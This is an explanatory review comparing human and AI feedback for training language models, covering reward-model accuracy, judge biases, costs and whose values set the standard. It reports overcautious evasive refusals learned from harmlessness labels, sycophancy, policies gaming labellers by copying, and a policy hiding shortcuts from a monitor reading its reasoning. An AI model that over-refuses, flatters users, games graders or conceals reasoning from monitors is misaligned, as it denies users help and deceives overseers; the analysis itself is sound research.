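Whether automatic feedback trains models as good as those trained on human feedback depends on where the automatic feedback comes from. In a 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, raters preferred a policy trained on human comparisons to one trained on a review classifier in 77% of cases. Policies trained on feedback from judge models have come much closer to those trained on human feedback. Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training policies on human and AI labels for the same replies. People liked the two policies about equally on summaries and helpful dialogue, and the one trained on AI labels did better on harmless dialogue.

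### Two sets of labels for the same replies

The team used existing datasets in which people had compared about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and more than 40,000 pairs of replies for each of the two dialogue tasks. They had a large PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a separate copy of the starting policy. The policies and reward models were all versions of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the study.

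Besides the source of their labels, the runs had two smaller differences. The AI labels were soft, while the human labels recorded only which reply the rater preferred. For summaries, each reward model also started from whichever version of PaLM 2 XS made it more accurate.

Human raters ranked replies from several policies to the same prompt, with no ties allowed. For harmlessness, they instead marked each reply as harmful or harmless, because many replies were equally safe and hard to rank. Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of replies.

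| Measure | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to the starting policy | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback preferred to the starting policy | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to the starting policy | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback preferred to the starting policy | 64% | 61% |
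| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: starting policy | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies: AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

The lead of AI feedback on harmlessness is statistically significant. The differences between AI and human feedback on the other two tasks are not.

The last column adjusts for length because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting policy (164 and 161 characters on average, compared with 132), and length can sway raters. The team fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. Adjusting for length removes more than half of the apparent improvement in summaries, equally for both kinds of feedback.

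A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the two are equal, because the test could have missed a small advantage for either side. If 500 of the rated sets applied to one comparison, the margin of error around a 50% win rate would be about plus or minus 4 points. The team also looked for differences in style. Policies trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while those trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind rating of 70 summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence found no significant difference.

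The study covered three tasks and one small policy model from 2023. It used REINFORCE, while many other projects use PPO. A larger policy might find more of the judge's mistakes, or might write replies that the judge is too weak to assess.

Direct scoring, in which the judge rates each reply during training, did at least as well as the usual method, even with a much smaller judge. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's labels. Head to head, direct scoring won 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some of the judge's knowledge and goes out of date. They compared direct scoring with human feedback only indirectly, through each policy's win rate against the starting policy.

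### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

Language models trained on AI feedback did no worse than those trained on human feedback, even though reward models trained on AI feedback did worse on the usual test. That test measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the reply a person preferred, on pairs it hasn't seen in training.

| Task | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels | Gap in points |
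|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% | 8.2 |
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% | 5.1 |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% | 2.4 |

Part of the explanation is that this test favours the model trained on human labels. That model's training labels come from the same dataset as the test labels, so it gains accuracy by learning those annotators' habits, which the people who judged the final policies may not share. The test also counts every pair equally, although misranking two nearly identical summaries does much less harm than preferring a false one.

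Another limit of accuracy is that it depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy learns from the size of the differences between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when the reward has low variance over the replies the starting policy is likely to write, both the reward and the true quality rise slowly, however accurate the reward model is. Their lower bound on training time grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

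Suppose a reward model scores gibberish at −1 and every fluent reply between 0.50 and 0.52, and ranks all replies with perfect accuracy. If a policy already writes fluently, its replies differ in reward by at most 0.02, so training barely changes it. A second reward model that ranks some pairs wrongly but spreads the fluent replies from 0 to 1 may improve the policy faster. The same reward model can also train one policy well and another poorly, because the two policies write different replies.

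Razin and colleagues proved some of their results only for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each reply. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some experiments, a proxy with higher variance trained a better policy than the ground-truth reward did. Lee and colleagues report the accuracy of their reward models but not the variance, so it is unknown whether variance explains their result.

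Lee and colleagues' comparison of a basic and a detailed prompt for labelling summaries makes it even clearer that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the policy. The detailed prompt gave labels that agreed with people slightly more often, but the reward model trained on them was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). People still preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. Here, the labels' agreement with people predicted the better policy and the reward model's accuracy didn't, though a single pair of policies can't establish a rule.

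### Safety comparisons

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues used models of up to 52 billion parameters to compare their method with human feedback. Crowdworkers held conversations with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. The team turned about 18,000 of these choices into separate Elo ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, models trained with AI harmlessness labels were less harmful than models trained with human labels for both qualities.

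This is good evidence for the whole method but weaker evidence about the effect of the labels' source. All the models were trained with human labels for helpfulness. The constitutional models also had supervised training, before reinforcement learning, on replies that a model had revised to be less harmful, while the human-feedback models started reinforcement learning from a pretrained model.

The instructions to the raters matter too. Bai and colleagues told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project in which raters were told only to choose the more harmless reply, which rewarded answers like "I can't answer that". The model trained on human labels was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it had learned. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, and the team suspects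 this was because it was becoming more evasive.

OpenAI ran a comparison in which the human labellers did know the standard. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) started from a policy trained only for helpfulness and added safety training in two ways. For one version, annotators with months of experience of the company's safety rules rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7, and the researchers used these ratings to train the reward model.

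For the other version, a language model graded each reply by answering narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply contained a short apology or criticised the user. The reward during PPO was the helpfulness reward plus a weighted sum of the resulting probabilities, with about 20 terms for each type of request. The team fitted the weights on machine-written replies whose correct ranking followed from the rules, and used 518 replies labelled by researchers to tune the grader's prompts.

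Researchers on the team then evaluated the largest policies, comparable in size to GPT-4, without knowing which policy had produced each reply. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Training | No disallowed content | Didn't refuse safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With AI-graded rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

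Which policy is better depends on how bad each error is compared with the other. F1 weights the two errors equally, and by that measure the policy trained on human labels did worse than one with no safety training. A developer who cared mostly about preventing disallowed content would still choose the policy trained on human labels. It also scored 99.8% for safety in an automated check on unsafe prompts from a public collection of chats, against 96.0% for the policy trained with AI-graded rules.

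The excessive refusals probably came more from gaps in the human data than from poor individual judgements. In the team's first run with human labels, the policy refused every safe request in the evaluation set because the data contained too few low-rated refusals. The policy in the table was trained after the team repaired the data. The machine-written replies had no such gap because the team could request one ideal reply, two flawed ones and one unacceptable one for each prompt. The rules also acted directly on the policy during training, while the human ratings acted through a reward model. The comparison is therefore between two complete methods, as in *Constitutional AI*.

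### Is the judge only a better teacher?

A model that can judge replies can also write them, so a developer could skip the judging and train the policy to imitate the judge's own replies. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* and found that it often worked as well as training on the judge's feedback, or better.

They were suspicious of a common recipe for open models. A model first imitates replies written by GPT-3.5, then learns from the preferences of GPT-4. The second stage improves the model, but it is also the first time that the stronger GPT-4 has any influence. The team trained several open models on the same prompts in four ways:

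- imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts
- imitating GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts, then learning from GPT-4's preferences on the rest, using DPO
- imitating GPT-4 on all the prompts
- imitating GPT-4 on 10% of the prompts, then learning from GPT-4's preferences on the rest.

The usual recipe beat imitation of GPT-3.5, often by more than 10 percentage points, but imitation of GPT-4 matched or beat the usual recipe for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the replies and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. The test should have favoured preference training, because the same model supplied the preferences and judged the final replies, using the same prompt.

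Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a toy problem that has 100 possible replies. The teacher's replies cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Imitation moves the student straight to the teacher's level. Preference training can only reinforce the best replies the student already writes, and the student writes almost none as good as the teacher's typical reply. If the student's samples did include replies above the 80th percentile, preference training could take it past the teacher.

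Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback. People judge replies more easily than they write them, so human preferences can improve on human demonstrations. For a language model, writing a reply may take less computation than comparing two, because it has to read both to compare them.

The critique doesn't undermine Lee and colleagues' main comparison, since both of their policies started from the same supervised model and differed mainly in their labels. But simply imitating the large judge might have matched both policies, and they didn't test this. AI feedback can still help without a stronger model, as it did when their helpful-dialogue policy learned from a frozen copy of itself. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) also argues that the most capable models don't necessarily give much better feedback, and studies weaker judges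 that first learn from some labelled data.

The critique also applies most directly to training on a fixed set of pairs. Reinforcement learning samples new replies as the policy improves, so it can find and reinforce replies that the starting model would rarely write.

Some current recipes openly rely on the gap between strong and weak models. Lambert describes two in which the preferred reply always comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, so the label depends only on which model wrote the reply. Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start by training on synthetic preferences with DPO or a similar method, because it is simple and works well.

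### What the same money buys

The main attraction of AI feedback is its low price, which does not show up in a comparison of equal numbers of labels. The price gap between AI and human labels has widened since Lee and colleagues' 2023 estimate, which left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge.

| Estimate | Human label | AI label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
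| Summaries, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.019 | 67 |
| Helpful dialogue, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.010 | 127 |

The 2026 figures come from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026). The AI price covers writing the conversation and both replies, then judging each pair 32 separate times, and nearly all of it goes on judging. Two judgements of a pair of summaries, as in Lee and colleagues' method, would cost about 0.12 cents, a fiftieth of the 2023 figure. The judge, Qwen3-32B, cost about a hundredth as much per token in July 2026 as GPT-4 did in 2023. The human price is a rough estimate based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers.

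Banerjee and colleagues gave each source of data the same budget. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred replies and then with DPO. They measured the win rate, which is how often another judge model preferred a trained model's reply to a reference reply.

For helpfulness, most of the gain from AI data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. After that the win rate levelled off, and for one model it fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. The same amount bought only 769 human-labelled examples, which hardly changed the models. With 10,000 human-labelled examples, which cost $13,000, two of the three models beat their best results with AI data.

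On summaries, models trained on human data never did as well as those trained on AI data. The best win rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 72% with AI data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 human-labelled examples and only returned to 41% at about 6,000.

A plausible explanation for the early plateau is that one model wrote all the examples and one judge labelled them, so later examples add little new information. Random human errors tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but an AI judge repeats the same errors. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) draws a similar contrast between the diversity of human judgements and the systematic biases of an AI judge.

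At these prices, $100 buys about 9,800 examples of AI data for helpfulness, nearly as many as $13,000 buys of human data. So with a similar number of examples, human data did at least as well as AI data for two of the models, but it cost far more.

These results can't separate the value of the labels from the quality of the replies. The AI data came from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and the trained models began by imitating its replies, so Sharma and colleagues' objection applies here too. The final judge was also a language model, which may favour machine-written text. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task, and the judge agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but the sample is small.

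The type of human data also made a large difference. Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes did worse than before training. Lee and colleagues had tried the same dataset, and neither human nor AI labels improved results meaningfully after adjusting for length. People may upvote Reddit replies because they are funny or visible, but if new labels from a judge didn't help either, the replies themselves were probably part of the problem.

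### Combining human and AI labels

Adding AI labels to human labels for the same quality hasn't helped so far. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on summaries, a policy trained on both kinds of label beat the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that wasn't significant. Banerjee and colleagues spent $13,000 on mixtures, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, lower than either human data alone or AI data alone.

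Both teams tested simple mixtures of human and AI feedback. Lee and colleagues suggest training on AI feedback first and then collecting human preferences on the improved policy's replies. Other researchers use a small set of human labels to correct the bias in a larger set of AI labels.

Using human feedback for helpfulness and AI feedback for safety, as *Constitutional AI* did, has worked better. Mu and colleagues likewise kept a helpfulness reward learned from human labels and used AI-graded rules for safety.

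### Speed and legibility

Automatic feedback also makes it faster to change what a policy learns. If a developer who relies on human feedback changes the standard for a good reply, people have to learn the new instructions and label thousands of pairs again. With a judge, the developer edits a principle and reruns the labelling. When the constitutional models became too harsh with users, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, and the models seemed to behave better. The older human labels, by contrast, still rewarded evasive replies that the team no longer wanted.

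A new principle still requires training a new reward model and running reinforcement learning again. Direct scoring removes the need for a new reward model, and Mu and colleagues' method nearly does, because fitting its few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. They also added their rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which made the policy safer and reduced its unnecessary refusals by 10% without relabelling the data.

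Written principles are also easier to inspect than preference labels. Bai and colleagues point out that even when developers publish tens of thousands of labels, nobody can read them all and summarise their combined effect. Their 16 principles fit on a few pages, and outsiders can argue about each one.

But a readable principle doesn't fully determine the labels. Mu and colleagues object that an instruction to choose the less harmful reply leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. Their narrower questions leave less room for interpretation, and developers can see how much weight each answer carries. A model can still answer a clear question wrongly. On the replies the researchers had labelled, the largest grader answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and the smallest 43.8%.

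## What mistakes does each source of feedback teach?

Human and machine judges both make mistakes. A reward model can learn any error that goes with a recognisable feature of the text, such as length or flattery, but it can't learn much from random errors.

### Noise and bias

Two hypothetical judges each pick the better of two replies 70% of the time, on a set of pairs where the better reply is the longer one half the time. The noisy judge is right 70% of the time regardless of length. The biased judge favours long replies, so it is right 95% of the time when the better reply is longer and 45% of the time when it is shorter.

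With enough labels, a reward model reproduces these rates. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better reply's score minus the worse reply's score equals the log odds that the judge picks the better reply.

| Pair | Noisy judge is right | Learned score gap | Biased judge is right | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply is longer | 70% | 0.85 | 95% | 2.94 |
| Better reply is shorter | 70% | 0.85 | 45% | −0.20 |

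The noisy judge and the biased judge are equally accurate, so a developer who measured only accuracy would miss the difference between them. The reward model trained on the noisy judge's labels ranks every pair correctly, because random errors shrink the gap between the two replies' scores without changing which is higher. The reward model trained on the biased judge's labels always ranks the longer reply first, so it is right on only half of the pairs.

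Taking a majority vote over more judges per pair reduces errors from noise but can increase errors from bias. A majority of 25 independent noisy judges is right about 98% of the time. On pairs where the better reply is shorter, a majority of 25 biased judges is right only 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a single biased judge.

Reinforcement learning can then amplify a small bias. With a beta of 0.1, a score advantage of 0.20 multiplies the odds of the longer, worse reply by about 7.4. If the two replies were equally likely at the start, the ideal policy gives the worse one 88% of the time.

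Noise still increases the number of labels needed. A judge who is right 60% of the time must supply roughly four times as many labels as one who is right 70% of the time to give the same information.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that averaging cancels raters' errors if the errors are independent across raters and over time, and centred on a stable preference. A lasting shift in one direction survives averaging even if the raters work independently. They suggest that stress could cause such a shift by leading raters in distressing conditions to favour replies that quickly and strongly validate the user's feelings. They propose tests of this hypothesis but present no data, and most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, not preference ranking. Their warning about quality control still applies to any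 shared error, because checking raters against one another won't expose a mistake they all make.

### Human labels are biased too

Human labels are noisy, and people often contrast them with biased AI labels. But disagreement between human labellers can also come from bias, since they may apply different standards. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, they matched their hired labellers 46% of the time and one another about 60% of the time. Those rates don't show how much of the disagreement was noise and how much was bias.

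The project's summarization models show a bias toward copying. After training on 60,000 human labels, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred an even simpler method, which copies the first three sentences of the text.

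Copying does have one real advantage, which is accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements that the source didn't support:

| Training | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news | Sentences copied whole, Reddit and news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 71% and 98% |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 6% and 30% |

The instructions asked labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying, so copying was a safe way for the policy to score well. Ziegler and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because it doesn't account for labellers' strong preference for the copied summaries over human-written ones. They suspect that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, which is much faster than checking its facts. New labels arrived throughout training, which made quality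 control harder, and the team didn't notice the shortcut in time. The final evaluation used the same instructions and labellers from the same company, so the shortcut probably inflated the win rates too.

Other human errors come from the instructions. The crowdworkers who labelled harmlessness for Bai and colleagues rewarded evasive replies because their instructions favoured such replies, so more careful raters would have rewarded them just as reliably.

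Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs rather than say what is true, also comes partly from human labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review the evidence. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and showed from existing preference data that people are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's views. Perez and colleagues found that larger models tend to be more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues worked out that, to a first approximation, training makes agreement with the user more common if the starting model's agreeing replies have a higher average reward than its other replies.

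A small difference is enough. If labellers choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time when the two replies are otherwise equal, the score gap is 0.20, the same gap that raised the longer reply to 88% in the earlier example. A judge model may have the same problem, because its training may have included such labels.

### What judge models reward

Research on judge models has concentrated on two errors besides position bias. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe them as preferences for longer answers and for models similar to the judge.

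Like AI judges, Lee and colleagues' human raters were swayed by length. But human labels usually come from many people, whose tastes vary, whereas one judge model often labels an entire dataset and applies the same preference throughout.

A judge's preference for similar models can be hard to spot in training. A developer may first train a policy to imitate a strong model, then use that model or a close relative as the judge. The judge can reward habits the policy learned by imitation, and if another relative runs the final evaluation, the scores will look like progress. Several experiments are open to this problem, which researchers call preference leakage. Sharma, Keh and colleagues used the same model to supply preferences and judge the final replies, as did Gunjal and colleagues with their rubrics. Neither design shows how much the overlap affected the results. An evaluation by people,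 or by a judge from an unrelated family of models, would make this clearer.

Bai and colleagues saw a different error in Constitutional AI models they had trained for too long. These models answered most provocative prompts with stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Each reply may well satisfy a principle that favors kindness, and a judge that compares two replies to a single prompt can't detect that the policy repeats the same line across prompts.

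The answers a judge scores highly can also differ from the ones readers respond to. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes, which removes much of the effect of a popular topic, and sorted them into four levels of engagement. They then asked language models to write an answer for each level. A separate model scored all the answers for logic, emotional appeal and expression. Its scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 100 questions.

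To make answers more engaging, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among the real answers, engagement rose with emotional appeal and vivid expression, and had a weak negative relationship with explicit reasoning. The team also fitted a rule that predicted the intended engagement level of the machine-written answers, then applied it to the real ones. For four model families, the correlation between predicted and actual engagement was between −0.04 and −0.10, so the rule was of no use for predicting engagement with real answers.

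The team then masked the over-explained passages and had a model rewrite them, keeping the stance and the facts. This reduced the measured gap by an average of 54.4%. People preferred the rewritten answers to matched real ones in 67.4% of comparisons, even though they more often judged the real ones to be human-written.

The experiment tests what models write when they aim for engagement, which is only indirect evidence about the labels they would give as judges. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on Reddit votes and found that votes are also a poor target. A developer of a medical assistant, for example, might reasonably want more explicit reasoning than a popular Reddit answer contains. The experiment does show that it is risky to rely on a language model's predictions of what people will like without checking them against people's actual responses.

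Users may already notice the effects of automatic grading. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one user's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model.

### Judging research proposals

Judges have the least help when nobody can check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) builds a test from one such task, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 motivating questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both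 and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time.

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were not reliably better than chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't rank the models. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but no other model gained consistently from it.

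Baig and colleagues traced part of the failure to a bias: against the rubric's instructions, the judges focused on how well a proposal answered its motivating question. The models' explanations suggested that this drove their choice 42% of the time when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when they answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points.

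Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Random guessing would have got about half of those right, so it was probably relying on a misleading feature, although 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

The same project shows how noisy expert judgement can be. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of researchers from the other discussion pair only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all levels of confidence. Agreement was 68% among the strongly confident judgements made after discussion, but these covered only 65 of the 353 comparisons. The 77% therefore describes how people do on pairs selected because people were likely to agree about them.

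The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. One reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The labels record which proposals the researchers preferred, and nobody has carried them out to see which would have worked. Low scores on this test also don't imply that a model is weak in general. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

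The results are discouraging for training on either source of labels. Most models' preferences between proposals would add little information, and so would most of the experts' preferences, unless someone discarded the ones the experts felt unsure about. But discarding those would remove the difficult cases where a policy most needs guidance.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

A small set of human labels can be used to estimate an AI judge's bias, even when thousands of AI labels outnumber it. Suppose a judge picks the longer reply in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On a separate sample of 500 pairs, the judge picks the longer reply 71% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time. The judge's estimated bias is 13 points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 57%. Pooling the 10,000 AI labels with the 500 human labels would give 69.4%, which leaves almost all of the bias in place.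 This may be one reason why Lee and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues saw no benefit from simple mixtures of the two.

Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = loss on the AI labels − average of w · (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The average covers the pairs that people have labelled. The judge labels these pairs too, so each pair has two labels and two losses. If the judge always agrees with people, the two losses are equal and the correction is zero.

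The weight w is needed when the human-labelled replies came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. It is the product of two ratios, one for each reply in a pair. Each ratio is the reply's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled data, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled data. If both replies are e² times as likely under the first model as under the second, the weight is e⁴, or about 55, and a few pairs can dominate the correction. Collecting the human labels on replies from the same model avoids this, because every weight is then 1.

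In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the method beat simple mixtures and nearly matched training on human-quality labels for every pair. Some of those labels came from a model used in place of people, so the experiments don't fully test the method on human preferences. A second version estimates preference probabilities directly, without relying on the Bradley-Terry model.

The gain depends on how good the judge is. In the example, if the judge and people disagree on a quarter of the 500 pairs, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, the same as the 500 human labels would give without any AI labels. If they disagree on 15% of the pairs, the margin falls to 3.3 points, about what 850 human labels would give. Giving a poor judge's labels less weight helps somewhat.

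The correction also assumes the human labels are correct, so applying it to the news summaries would have taught an unbiased judge to reward copying. It reflects the judge's bias on only one set of replies, and that bias may change as the policy learns to write differently.

### Several judges and human audits

Like an ensemble of reward models, a group of judges reduces only the errors its members don't share. Suppose nine judges are each wrong on 25% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 5% of pairs. If instead they all make the same mistake on 15% of pairs and err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong on just over 15%. Judge models learn from much of the same text and sometimes from one another's output, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Combining models from different families should at least reduce self-preference, and changing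 the written principle from pair to pair, as Bai and colleagues did, reduces dependence on one wording.

Human audits can find shared errors if the auditors know what to look for. A useful audit compares replies that differ in one feature suspected of biasing the judge, such as length or agreement with the user, and counts how often the judge chooses each kind. Banerjee and colleagues checked 50 comparisons for each task, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a moderate bias could go unnoticed. A sample of 50 replies also has only a 22% chance of including an error that occurs in one reply in 200.

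Auditors also need more time than the original labellers had, or a different standard. People who judge summaries by whether they copy the source, because that is quick to check, will approve a policy that copies. Ziegler and colleagues learned more from comparing a few dozen summaries with their sources than from win rates based on thousands of judgements.

A developer who finds an error may want to penalise it automatically, but this can backfire if the penalty responds to signs of the error instead of the error itself. Suppose a policy takes shortcuts and mentions them in its written reasoning, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning penalises each mention. The policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and the monitor can't distinguish the two. Written reasoning is more useful for audits if no penalty is based on it, because training then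 doesn't directly reward the model for hiding anything there.

### Who chooses the standard?

Calling a label biased assumes a standard to measure it against. Someone chooses that standard in every method, though not always openly.

| Source of feedback | Who sets the standard | Whose view can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference labels | The developer, through instructions, and the labellers who interpret them | Minorities among the labellers, and everyone outside the group |
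| Reward classifier | Whoever defined the classes and labelled the examples | People who would draw the line between classes elsewhere |
| Judge model | The authors of the principles or rubric, and whoever trained the judge | People who had no part in writing or training either |
| Programmed check | Whoever wrote the check | People who value something that the check doesn't measure |

Reward model training treats disagreement about values the same way as noise in the labels. Suppose every labeller answers carefully, and 60% prefer a warm, chatty style while 40% prefer a plain one. The learned score gap is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Suppose also that the two styles were equally common at the start and the KL penalty coefficient (beta) is 0.1. The ideal policy then writes in the chatty style 98% of the time, so the style that 40% of labellers prefer almost disappears from the output.

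Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, show how common such differences are. They analysed instructions of two to five sentences that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imagined AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the instructions. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the model to include unpopular views. Some respondents asked for human-like behaviour or safety restrictions, while others rejected them.

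The percentages are rough. Respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers writing down whatever came to mind, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it. The two human coders agreed only moderately on which values an answer expressed (kappa = 0.49). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also take persistent false statements by leading models as a sign that training fails to identify what people want. That inference is weaker, because a model can state falsehoods because it lacks knowledge or because labellers couldn't check its claims.

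Replacing labellers with written principles doesn't settle whose values count. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that a small group wrote the principles for Constitutional AI. One principle is meant to represent most of the world by favouring the reply "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". The model judging the replies then has to predict what that audience would think. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to involve the public in writing such principles, and all the participants were from the United States.

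Some methods preserve disagreement among annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite two examples. Jury learning, by Gordon and colleagues, keeps dissenting annotators' views instead of merging them into one majority label. In work by Davani and colleagues, models that preserved individual views sometimes did better on subjective tasks. A single policy still needs a default answer, and many of the survey's respondents had suggested addressing this by separating what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. A written principle can record that distinction, which is lost in a choice between two replies.
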